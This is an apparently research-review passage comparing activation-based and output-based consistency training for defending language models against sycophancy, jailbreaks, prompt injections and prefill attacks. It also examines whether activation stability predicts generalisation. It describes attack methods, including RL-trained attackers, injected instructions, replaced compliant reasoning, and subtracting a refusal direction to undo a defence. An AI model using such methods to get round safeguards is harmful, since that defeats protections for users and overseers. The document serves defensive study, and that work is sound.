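Irpan and colleagues compared the methods on four open-weight Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the sycophancy experiments, they trained on three sets of multiple-choice questions and tested on a fourth, MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects.

They also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a model answers it. They kept only requests that the model refused in plain form and answered in disguised form, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs. To check for excessive caution, they counted how often the trained models answered benign requests that look harmful. Each cell below gives the percentages for the untrained model, ACT and BCT, in that order. The last two columns each average two test sets.

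| Model | Avoids the user's wrong suggestion | Accuracy on clean questions | Jailbreak ASR | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 61.0 / 58.6 / 61.6 | 46.8 / 19.4 / 9.5 | 82.5 / 81.6 / 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 76.9 / 77.7 / 78.7 | 57.9 / 19.1 / 10.5 | 83.9 / 85.4 / 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 65.9 / 66.5 / 66.0 | 70.1 / 57.8 / 27.0 | 93.8 / 94.8 / 89.2 |
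| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 81.4 / 83.3 / 82.3 | 66.0 / 47.5 / 14.7 | 95.1 / 97.1 / 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 90.3 / 87.8 / 89.1 | 57.5 / 38.1 / 5.7 | 93.8 / 88.3 / 75.5 |

The two methods perform about equally on sycophancy for the Gemma models. On Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions before training, BCT gained 3 points, while ACT gained almost nothing and lost some accuracy.

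On jailbreaks, BCT had the lower ASR in all five models. On Gemini, its ASR was 5.7%, compared with 38.1% for ACT, but it answered only 75.5% of the benign requests, compared with 88.3% for ACT. The benign figures are less certain because they rest on 191 prompts, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Irpan and colleagues chose each model's settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some other BCT settings gave smaller safety gains with less loss of helpfulness. ACT had trouble reducing jailbreaks much at any setting they tried.

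Training Gemini on refusals from an older Gemini model, with no consistency target, resulted in an ASR of 12.6% and 85.1% of benign requests answered. The ASR was much lower than with ACT, and the share of benign requests answered was only about 3 percentage points lower, so good jailbreak resistance doesn't depend on matching activations. Adding ACT to BCT didn't help. The combination had an ASR of 6.6% and answered 75.7% of benign requests, though ACT's weight may have been too small to matter in that run. In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall, mainly because it is simpler to use.

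### Stable behaviour without stable activations

Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B with each method while tracking the other method's loss. ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. BCT increased the activation distance, even though it improved resistance to sycophancy as much as ACT did.

For example, suppose the last activation has three coordinates, and the model answers correctly when $h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3$ is positive. On the clean prompt the activation is (3, 0, 0), so the score is 3. The user's suggestion changes the activation to (3, 2, 0), which lowers the score to −1 and makes the answer wrong. ACT trains the model to return to (3, 0, 0). BCT only has to make the score positive, which it can do by moving the activation to (3, 2, 4). The third coordinate then cancels the suggestion's effect and brings the score back to 3. But the second coordinate still represents the suggestion, and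 the squared distance from the clean activation has risen from 4 to 20.

Stable behaviour therefore does not require stable activations, but the measurement on Gemma is weaker evidence for this than the example is. The plotted distance appears to be the ACT loss, whose target comes from the frozen original model. This distance would also have risen if BCT had shifted the activations for both prompts by the same amount.

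Gautam and colleagues measured the size of the shift in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had no consistency training. Jailbreak text changed the vectors that attention uses by almost the same amount whether the model went on to refuse or to comply, and it drew attention away from the request about equally in both cases. In a follow-up with one fixed jailbreak prompt and many sampled replies, a linear classifier could often predict the outcome from the activations in two of three models. But the classifier read the activations after the reply had begun, when the first words may already have revealed the outcome.

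### Reasoning models and trained attackers

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares ACT and BCT on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. BCT trains the model to reproduce the whole reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens. ACT works on only about six tokens, the formatting markers between the user's message and the start of the model's reasoning, because a disguised request may share no other text with the plain one. Both methods also include training on ordinary prompts to limit side effects.

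Besides jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues tested prompt injections, in which text inside a document or other input gives the model an instruction that competes with the user's. The injected instructions were harmless, such as starting the reply with a particular word. Some tests used a fixed list of attacks. For others, they trained a smaller language model with reinforcement learning to write attacks, training it afresh against each defended model. This attacker had eight attempts at each injection example and up to forty at each jailbreak, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives ASR in per cent for the untrained model, ACT and BCT.

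| Model | Fixed injections, one benchmark | Injections, trained attacker | Jailbreaks, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0 / 0.7 / 0.6 | 100.0 / 63.0 / 80.6 | 100 / 14 / 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.4 / 0.7 / 0.4 | 96.3 / 59.3 / 94.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 56.7 / 16.5 / 13.6 | 90.9 / 49.5 / 42.6 | 97 / 0 / 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.3 / 29.6 / 4.4 | 100.0 / 37.0 / 57.4 | 94 / 1 / 1 |
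| Gemma-4-E4B | 24.4 / 0.0 / 0.1 | 100.0 / 96.3 / 98.1 | 88 / 33 / 57 |

The reversal is sharpest for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. BCT did far better than ACT on the fixed injections (4.4% against 29.6%) and also did better on the two other fixed benchmarks. Against the trained attacker, ACT did better (37.0% against 57.4%), and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

The trained attacker's 37.0% success rate against the ACT model is oddly low. It had eight attempts, yet did slightly worse than the fixed injections on the benchmark that supplied its examples, which succeeded 39.3% of the time with a single attempt each. Against the BCT model, fixed injections succeeded 27.6% of the time and the trained attacker 57.4%. The order of the two models reversed because reinforcement learning improved on the fixed attacks only against the BCT model. The ACT model may really be harder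 to attack, or its attacker's training may have gone badly. Shah and colleagues appear to have trained only one attacker per defended model, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

There are two exceptions to ACT's lead on injections. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT had the lower ASR, but the model's accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary tasks collapsed from 69.6% to 6.7%. Settings that preserved its accuracy weakened the defence. On Gemma-4-E4B, the attacker beat both methods almost every time. (A second table in the paper puts both at 100%.)

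ACT often reduced general ability more than BCT did. After jailbreak training, accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points with ACT and by 0.4 to 2.4 points with BCT. After injection training, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 88.8% to 72.1% with ACT, but only to 86.0% with BCT.

Under attack, the difference for GPT-OSS-20B was larger. The BCT model completed the user's task without obeying the injection in at least one of eight attempts on 68.5% of examples, compared with 39.8% for the ACT model. The ACT model never obeyed the injection on 63.0% of examples, so on at least 23% it neither obeyed the injection nor completed the user's task in any of its eight attempts. A small language model judged whether the replies completed the task, so the exact share is uncertain. For the two Qwen3 models and Phi-4-reasoning, ACT led to more completed tasks under attack than BCT, although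 the difference for Qwen3-8B was small.

### A direction that controls refusal

Shah and colleagues then looked for what ACT had changed. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the formatting markers, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$d_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{ACT}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{original}}}{\big\lVert \bar h_\ell^{\text{ACT}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{original}} \big\rVert}$$

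If this direction is responsible for the defence, adding a multiple $\alpha$ of it to the original model's later layers should make that model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model should undo the effect of the training. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen3-8B.

| $\alpha$ | Original model plus direction, jailbreaks | ACT model minus direction, jailbreaks | Original model plus direction, benign prompts |
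|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.7% |

At $\alpha = 10$, the two models almost exchanged behaviour, but a fifth of benign prompts were refused. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same exchange but refused 56% of benign prompts. The results for the other three models were partial. For example, subtracting the direction from the ACT version of Gemma-4-E4B had no effect, and GPT-OSS-20B produced unusable output in two of the three tests. In addition, the "single" direction consists of a separate vector at each layer.

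This finding suggests that stability may contribute less to ACT's success against jailbreaks than the loss implies. The clean prompts in jailbreak training are harmful requests in plain form, which the original model generally refuses. Their activations just before the reply presumably all contain something like a decision to refuse. Training the model to match those activations on disguised requests would then resemble training it on the label "refuse". One could test this by matching each disguised request to the activations of a different refused request. If that worked equally well, ACT's success would not depend on consistency between two versions of the same request.

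ACT acts before the reasoning starts, so replacing the reasoning does less to weaken it. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that concluded in favour of complying. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of these jailbreaks, while the BCT versions of most of the five models complied. BCT teaches a model to refuse after reasoning that leads to refusal, so replacing that reasoning removes much of the training's effect.

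### MLP states, attention and other threats

Gautam and colleagues extended the comparison to MLPCT, which matches the states inside the MLPs, and AttCT, which matches attention weights. They measured sycophancy as the rise in a model's probability of choosing a wrong answer when the user suggests it. Averaged over five models, ACT cut this rise on MMLU to 3% of its original size, AttCT to 8.5%, MLPCT to 10% and BCT to 95%.

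In the jailbreak tests, AttCT lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on one test set from 35% to 27%, while BCT and MLPCT changed it by no more than 2 points. However, AttCT raised the ASR of Qwen3-4B, which refused nearly everything before training, from 6% to 27%. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether ACT was included in the jailbreak tests.

All the activation methods failed in multi-turn conversations. When a user keeps rejecting its answers, Gemma-3-27B tends to produce replies that resemble emotional distress. After twenty rejections on general prompts, a judge model rated 62% of the replies as highly distressed. Training with BCT reduced this to 0%, while ACT, AttCT and MLPCT raised it to between 85% and 90%. Ordinary instruction tuning also raised it, to 78%, so fine-tuning itself may explain part of the increase.

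Gautam and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that most of the tokens the penalty covers, such as those in the rejections, have no counterpart in the clean prompt. The altered prompt contains many turns of conversation, while the clean prompt is only the first question. BCT avoids this problem because it needs only a target reply. Its targets were also unusually informative, since another model could rewrite them in a suitable tone.

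ACT also fails against prefilled answers, because they leave the prompt's activations unchanged. BCT reduced the extra compliance from such attacks to zero in both models tested. ACT barely changed it in Llama-3.1-8B, from 52% to 50%, and raised it from 36% to 80% in Gemma-3-27B. A loss of exactly zero would leave a model unchanged, so some other part of the training set-up must have caused the increase in Gemma.

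This result differs from that of the ACT models that refused even after compliant reasoning because the training pairs were different. Gautam and colleagues trained on pairs that differed only in the prefilled text, which doesn't change the activations before the reply, so ACT could learn nothing from them. Shah and colleagues trained on jailbreaks, which do change those activations, and then tested jailbreaks with added reasoning. ACT can evidently give some protection against prefilled text, but only when trained on another kind of attack.

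Gautam and colleagues tested three trained versions of Gemma-3-27B on four threats each to see whether training against one threat helps with others. Lower is better in every column. Sycophancy is measured relative to the untrained model, and distress is the judge's average score on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak ASR | Distress | Extra compliance from prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
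| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on distress | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training with MLPCT on sycophancy improved resistance to prefills but increased distress, so training on one behaviour can improve or worsen others. The other rows are harder to interpret. BCT on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but did not improve jailbreak resistance, so it is doubtful that the model learned a defence against jailbreaks and generalised it. Some of the improvement may come from fine-tuning in general, since ordinary instruction tuning lowered the distress score to 3.20.

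The paper's main example of harmful transfer is a jump in jailbreak ASR to 0.87 after BCT on distress. But an appendix gives 0.87 as the share of harmful requests from the same dataset that this model refused, up from 0.49, which would mean the training made the model much safer. One of the two must be a mistake, so this result can't be used as evidence that the training made the model more or less safe.

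Gautam and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B to analyse how the methods work. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT shifted the activations in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 at layer 13. BCT's shift was nearly unrelated to theirs at that layer and partly opposed to theirs at layer 28. The researchers conclude that BCT learns a different correction. However, in their sycophancy tests, BCT barely changed this model's measure on MMLU, which was 0.520 before training and 0.524 after. If the analysis used the same trained model, it compares three effective methods with an ineffective one.

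The 78% recovery from patching a single activation covers only questions that the original model got wrong and the trained one got right, so the two models score 0% and 100% by construction. The patched layer, 26, was the best in a sweep over layers, and the activation came from the last token of the prompt, which the model uses to compute its answer. Copying that token's activation after the final layer would automatically recover 100%. Still, the result shows that most of what ACT changed is present in one vector by layer 26. Copying activations from early layers, or from the BCT model, recovered little.

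### Why the studies disagree about robustness

Irpan and colleagues found BCT more robust than ACT to jailbreaks in every model, but when Shah and colleagues trained an attacker, they found ACT at least as robust as BCT in every model. The type of attacker can't fully explain this difference, because ACT also did better on fixed jailbreaks in some of the reasoning models. In Qwen3-1.7B, the attack success rate on fixed jailbreaks was 2.4% with ACT and 51.0% with BCT.

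The amount of training data probably matters. Shah and colleagues trained on about 100 jailbreak pairs per model, roughly a tenth as many as Irpan and colleagues used. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Imran, Gupta and colleagues found that BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to significantly reduce the influence of misleading cues. A shortage of examples may affect ACT less, because each pair provides a target at every layer and Shah and colleagues repeated their small dataset for up to 70 epochs.

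The studies also tuned their methods differently. Irpan and colleagues searched over learning rates for every method, while Shah and colleagues adjusted ACT's adapters for each model but mostly used one recipe for BCT. Gautam and colleagues gave BCT so little effective training that it barely reduced sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B, whereas Irpan and colleagues used BCT to raise the same model's resistance from 62.1% to 74.0%. ACT's large lead in Gautam and colleagues' study is therefore partly due to undertrained BCT.

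Reasoning probably also contributes to the difference between the methods. Without it, BCT teaches the first words of a refusal almost directly, whereas a model that reasons has to reach the refusal through a long trace that a new attack can redirect. The experiment with replaced reasoning supports this explanation. A proper test would run both methods on the same model with reasoning on and off, using the same data and equal tuning.

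Gautam, Shah and colleagues suggest matching activations when added text causes the failure and each token has a clean counterpart, and matching outputs when the failure develops during the reply. The sycophancy, prefill and multi-turn results fit this rule. The Gemini jailbreak results do not, because those jailbreaks came from text added around a request and BCT still did much better.

### Whether unseen attacks count as new data

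Safety researchers call an attack out-of-distribution if it was absent from training, but such attacks vary greatly in how far they are from the training data. Irpan and colleagues test sycophancy with new questions that contain a familiar kind of cue. For jailbreaks, they mix attacks seen in training with unseen ones and report a single rate, so their results don't show how well either method handles the unseen attacks.

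In the persona experiments, BCT on the Hitler persona alone stopped a Gemma model from adopting any of the 44 personas. But the four test questions were among the 19 used in training, so a model that had learned fixed answers to those four would get the same perfect score. MLPCT also reduced persona adoption to zero, but the alignment score for each of the 20 harmless personas was exactly 60, which suggests that the model gave a stock reply.

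Attack tests have another weakness as evidence of generalisation because the desired answer is nearly always a refusal. A model that refused everything would resist every new jailbreak. A low ASR on unseen attacks therefore means little unless the model also answers benign requests at a high rate, preferably ones that resemble the attacks. BCT's result on Gemini and ACT's on GPT-OSS-20B look less impressive by this standard.

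Tests with new kinds of misleading cue are more informative because the right answer varies from question to question. Chua and colleagues trained with one kind of cue and reduced biased reasoning on eight others. Imran and colleagues used BCT to train models on misleading arguments, then tested five other cues. The average influence of these cues fell in Llama-3.1-8B but not in GPT-OSS-20B, where the only multi-turn cue became more effective. In both models, BCT also made the reasoning less likely to mention a cue that had changed the answer. The visible reasoning became more consistent even though cues still influenced the answers. Imran and colleagues didn't test ACT in these experiments.

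The closest equivalent for activation methods comes from Gautam and colleagues, who gave their sycophancy-trained models a separate test of agreement with users that includes political and philosophical opinions. Before training, the models agreed 90% of the time, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. Afterwards they agreed 80% of the time with ACT and 84% with MLPCT and AttCT. These three methods had removed at least 90% of the effect of a familiar cue, but on this test they removed at most a quarter of the agreement above 50%. BCT reduced agreement to 78%, mostly because of one model, although it had hardly changed the response to the familiar cue.

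## Whether measured stability predicts performance across models and questions

An engineer choosing between several trained models may have no labelled examples from the setting where the chosen model will run. If stability predicted performance there, the engineer could disturb each model's inputs, measure how far its activations or answers moved, and pick the most stable model. The claim that stability predicts performance can hold even if the causal claim fails.

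### Rank correlation and partial correlation

Stability scores and accuracies have different units, so many studies compare orderings instead of raw values. Take four invented models:

| Model | Stability | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 50% |
| B | 0.4 | 65% |
| C | 0.5 | 60% |
| D | 0.9 | 70% |

In five of the six pairs of models, the more stable model is also more accurate. The exception is B and C. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, here 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks, here 0.8. Both range from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones, and unrelated orderings give values near zero.

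A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities go together after allowing for a third. Let $S$ be stability, $O$ OOD accuracy and $I$ in-distribution accuracy, and let $r$ be the correlation between two of them. Then

$$r_{SO \cdot I} = \frac{r_{SO} - r_{SI}\, r_{IO}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SI}^2)(1 - r_{IO}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{SI} = 0.8$ and $r_{IO} = 0.9$. If stability correlates with OOD accuracy at 0.72, the numerator of the partial correlation is $0.72 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0$. Stability then adds nothing to a prediction based on in-distribution accuracy, despite the high raw correlation. If the raw correlation were 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.31.

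### Predicting performance on familiar data

The first large studies covered in-distribution performance. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks on two sets of images, varying seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate. They then compared 40 measures with the generalisation gap, the error rate on new data minus that on the training data.

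A measure can correlate with generalisation across a set of networks merely because it tracks one setting that varies between them, such as depth. Jiang and colleagues found that a measure which captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would reach a Kendall correlation of 0.362. They therefore also computed the correlation among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this test.

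Measures of sharpness, meaning how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall, but they measure the stability of the loss rather than of the activations. A measure more closely tied to activations did badly. It multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, which gives a worst-case limit on how much a disturbance can grow. This limit correlated strongly with generalisation in the wrong direction, as networks with a higher limit tended to have smaller generalisation gaps.

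They didn't add each measure to the training loss because a penalty can fail if it makes training harder or if ordinary training already keeps the measure low. So if a consistency penalty fails, that doesn't show that stability is a poor predictor of generalisation.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging a measure's accuracy over settings because a high average can hide a complete failure in one of them. A measure that orders 95% of pairs correctly in nine settings and none in a tenth still averages 85.5%. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs and judged each by its worst setting. By that standard, none did better than chance, because every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction for the change in error.

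Most measures predicted generalisation adequately when the amount of training data changed, but all of them predicted it poorly when width and depth changed. *Position* (2025) also calls many generalisation measures for deep learning fragile.

Activation stability had a more direct test in a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. Entrants had to predict the test error of trained networks from their weights and training data. The networks were all almost 100% accurate on the training data, so training accuracy was no help. Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, describe the entry that came fifth. It adds noise to a layer's input and computes

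$$\beta = \frac{1}{\nu}\,\frac{\lVert z' - z\rVert^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

where $z$ is the layer's output before the activation function, $z'$ is the same output with noise, and $\nu$ sets the size of the noise relative to the input. The entry averages the logarithm of $\beta$ over layers and training examples.

$\beta$ is closely related to the layer cushion $\mu$, which Arora and colleagues compute for each example in their compression bound. If a layer has no constant terms and its input has $d$ coordinates, the average of $\beta$ over the noise is $1/(d\mu^2)$. For the earlier matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1, $\beta$ is about 0.5 for the input (1, 0) and about 450 for (0, 1). Like the cushion, $\beta$ doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights.

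The competition scored each measure by its mutual information with the test error, after allowing for the networks' settings. A score of zero means that the measure is uninformative. The organisers used three groups of networks, and Morwani and colleagues tried several measures on each:

| Measure | Public group | Development group | Private group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise stability, layer by layer | 2.66 | 1.45 | 6.51 |
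| Noise stability, input to output | 6.21 | 1.64 | 2.10 |
| All-layer margin | 12.79 | 3.30 | 2.50 |
| Output margin and Jacobian | 2.81 | 9.38 | 4.01 |

A different measure scores highest in each column. Layer-by-layer stability did best on the private group, which decided the competition, but its score there is an average over four tasks, on which it scored 7.76, 8.02, 0.67 and 9.58. On the task where it scored 0.67, output stability scored 5.77. Activation stability evidently carries some information about test error, but nobody could have known beforehand which tasks it would work on. Mutual information also ignores direction, so a high score could mean that stable networks did worse.

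### Predicting performance on data from other sources

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, turned to unfamiliar data. They collected 150 image classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes. The test sets included sketches, artistic renditions, blurred photographs and photographs chosen because an earlier network got them wrong. For each test picture, they compared the model's prediction with its prediction on a rotated or colourless copy. Their score, effective invariance, is

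$$\text{EI} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{p\,p'} & \text{if the model predicts the same class both times}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities that the model gives to its predicted classes. The score needs no labels and uses only outputs.

Models with higher effective invariance were much more accurate. For rotation, the ordinary correlation between effective invariance and accuracy was above 0.9 on most test sets, both in and out of distribution. On the two hardest sets, it stayed above 0.88, but rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.86.

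Effective invariance measures confidence as well as stability. A model that gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9 on both pictures scores 0.9, and one that gives it 0.4 on both scores 0.4, even though neither model's prediction changed. Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is zero for both of these models. It worked well on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a correlation of −0.86 (negative because a larger divergence means less stability). On three OOD sets the correlations were −0.17, +0.13 and −0.30. Hard pictures often make a model spread its probabilities over many classes, and such a flat prediction can change very little because the model cannot identify what the picture shows.

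Average confidence alone was also a poor predictor on the OOD sets, and checking only whether the predicted class stayed the same was a weaker predictor than effective invariance. It seems to matter that a model is both confident and consistent, and a consistency penalty rewards only consistency.

The rotation result is also curious because the shift from photographs to sketches doesn't involve rotation. Rotation invariance seems to indicate a generally good model rather than protection against that particular shift. Consistent with this, models trained on far more pictures had both higher invariance and higher accuracy. Fourteen networks trained with strong data augmentation, which teaches invariance more deliberately, followed the trend on ordinary photographs and artistic renditions but departed from it on the hard photographs. An invariance score may therefore predict accuracy less well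 for models trained to be invariant than for models that weren't.

In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022) alter an input many times and record the largest share of the copies that a classifier assigns to any one class. This measures the classifier's outputs rather than its hidden representations, and it correlated strongly with out-of-domain accuracy across more than 4,600 image and text classifiers.

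Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found that the standard theory of domain adaptation poorly explained differences in performance between models trained on data from some sources and tested on data from another. Better predictors included the entropy of the predictions, a property of the outputs, and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the features of whole domains. Neither measures how one example's activations respond to a perturbation.

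### Whether accuracy already explains the correlation

Accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data by itself. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported a strong correlation between the two. Better models may also be more invariant, in which case invariance would correlate with accuracy on unfamiliar data even if it added no information.

Deng and colleagues don't report the numbers needed to judge the size of this problem. Suppose effective invariance correlates with OOD accuracy at 0.92 and with in-distribution accuracy at 0.93. If the two accuracies correlate at 0.85, the partial correlation between invariance and OOD accuracy, controlling for in-distribution accuracy, is 0.67, so invariance adds a lot. The partial correlation falls to 0.32 if the accuracies correlate at 0.95, and to 0.12 if they correlate at 0.98. So even when invariance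 correlates with OOD accuracy above 0.9, it can be either very useful or nearly redundant to someone who already knows the models' in-distribution accuracy. Most developers know it because they have labelled data from the training source.

A more convincing test would compare models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy but different OOD accuracy. Yang and Park's 278 transformers, whose pretraining losses lay within a 5% band, would suit this test, but nobody seems to have measured how stable their activations are under noise.

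*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) accounts for performance on clean data, but it measures a different kind of stability. The method randomly splits the coordinates of the activation vectors into two halves, measures the distances between inputs within each half, and correlates the two sets of distances. The score is high when the halves agree, for example when both place cats nearer to dogs than to cars. The method does not disturb the inputs or activations. Rotating one set of activations, which loses no information, lowered the score from 0.903 to almost zero.

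Raju tested whether this score predicted how much a representation's estimated usefulness for classification dropped when images were corrupted, using 170 pretrained vision models. If stability protected against corruption, the partial correlation between the score and this drop would be negative. It was −0.03 on CIFAR-100 and +0.26 on CIFAR-10, so stability showed no consistent benefit.

Raju also varied the stability score by training the same image network with SAM at several radii, using fifteen seeds for each. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.806 without SAM to 0.872, and at a radius of 0.05 it was higher than without SAM for every seed. Test accuracy stayed between 94.91% and 95.56% across the sweep. On CIFAR-100, the score rose from 0.805 to 0.822, and accuracy stayed between 76.96% and 78.05%.

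The score can therefore change reliably with little change in accuracy, although the top of the CIFAR-10 accuracy range still has about an eighth fewer errors than the bottom. The ranges alone don't show whether accuracy rose and fell with stability. The score measures agreement between coordinates, so the result isn't direct evidence about LNSR or other penalties on movement.

### Stable questions within one model

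Besides ranking models, one can ask which of a single model's answers to trust. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. In one case, a model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but shifting the picture by just two pixels changed its answer to "no".

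One study altered each picture in 27 ways, such as shifting, cropping, rotating or overlaying text, and also reworded the questions. A question counts as stable if the answer never changes. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 7% of the altered pictures produced a different answer, but 36% of the questions had at least one alteration that changed the answer. Stable questions were much more likely to be answered correctly.

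More surprisingly, the stability of small open models predicted which questions much larger closed models would get right. A small model's stability can't cause a different model to answer correctly, so the most likely explanation is that some questions are easier, and most models answer easy questions both stably and correctly. Difficulty then plays the same role across questions that in-distribution accuracy plays across models. Stability can still help someone decide which answers to check, but this correlation doesn't show that increasing stability would improve accuracy, because making a model's answer to a hard question more stable wouldn't make the question easier.

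Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, did a similar study of activations in language models. They used 4,411 facts and maths problems, and asked about each one in its original form and with changes to the wording, format, context or language. Their measure, latent state stability (LSS), works like this:

1. Record the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the answer starts, in the last quarter of the layers. A linear map puts all these layers into one space.
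2. Average the vectors for each kind of change, so that all the rewordings of a question give one vector.
3. Use the other questions to estimate what each kind of change does in general, and undo it with a rotation, a rescaling and a shift.
4. Measure how far the result is from the vector for the original question, and divide by the typical distance between two different items of the same type.

If $d$ is this relative distance, after taking the median over the kinds of change and averaging over layers, then

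$$\text{LSS} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

An LSS of 0.5 means that changing the form of a question moved its vector as far as the typical distance between the vectors for two different facts, such as two people's native languages. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407 on factual questions, which implies an average $d$ of at least 1.46. Even after the correction, a question in a new form was usually further from its original than two different facts were from each other.

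Shi and colleagues tested whether models still answer stable questions correctly after the questions are changed. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They then held back one kind of change at a time, calculated the stability score (LSS) from the other kinds, and measured accuracy on questions changed in the held-back way. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B was correct on 83.8% of high-stability questions and 66.3% of low-stability questions, a large gap of 17.5 percentage points.

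The activations added less to the prediction of failures when outputs were also available. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict failures and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Features available to the classifier | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0.5993 | 0.7150 |
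| Outputs and LSS | 0.6102 | 0.7169 |
| Outputs, LSS and KTS | 0.6154 | 0.7333 |

LSS raised the score by 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one. KTS, a related measure, checks whether the distances between items in a group keep the same order when the questions change. It gives every item in the group the same value, so some of its contribution may come from differences in difficulty between types of fact. Most of the information stability provides about upcoming failures seems to be available already in the model's outputs.

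LSS also differs from the consistency penalties in which movement it counts. ACT and LNSR penalise all of the movement, but LSS would discard most of it, because undoing the shared effect of each kind of change removed between 93.2% and 95.8% of the squared movement. A model could therefore have a high consistency penalty and a high LSS if every question's representation moved in the same way.

### Why stability doesn't rank the language models

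Shi and colleagues compared 16 models from four families. The table lists the averages over facts and maths, with each family's models in order of size. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and stability.

| Family | Accuracy, smallest to largest | LSS, smallest to largest | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.696, 0.756, 0.784, 0.811 | 0.475, 0.516, 0.545, 0.480 | 0.4 |
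| OLMo-2 | 0.419, 0.659, 0.709, 0.755 | 0.431, 0.542, 0.606, 0.532 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.338, 0.554, 0.697, 0.716 | 0.585, 0.677, 0.650, 0.684 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 | 0.342, 0.499, 0.565, 0.778 | 0.538, 0.617, 0.646, 0.666 | 1.0 |

Across all 16 models, the rank correlation between measured stability and performance is −0.02, so choosing a model by its stability would work about as well as choosing at random.

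Stability can predict which questions a model gets right without predicting which models are more accurate. Suppose model A gets 60% of its stable questions right and 40% of its unstable ones, while model B gets 90% and 70%. Both models do 20 percentage points better on stable questions. But if A has a higher average stability score, the more stable model is the less accurate one. Comparing questions within a single model avoids this problem, because whatever sets that model's average stability is the same for every question.

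Some of the average LSS values have little to do with knowledge. Gemma-3-1B answered only 2.2% of the maths problems correctly, yet its LSS on maths was 0.684, higher than that of any Qwen or OLMo model. Its vectors moved little when the problems changed form, but its answers were wrong in nearly every form. Qwen2.5-32B had an LSS of 0.565 on the same problems and answered 75.6% correctly.

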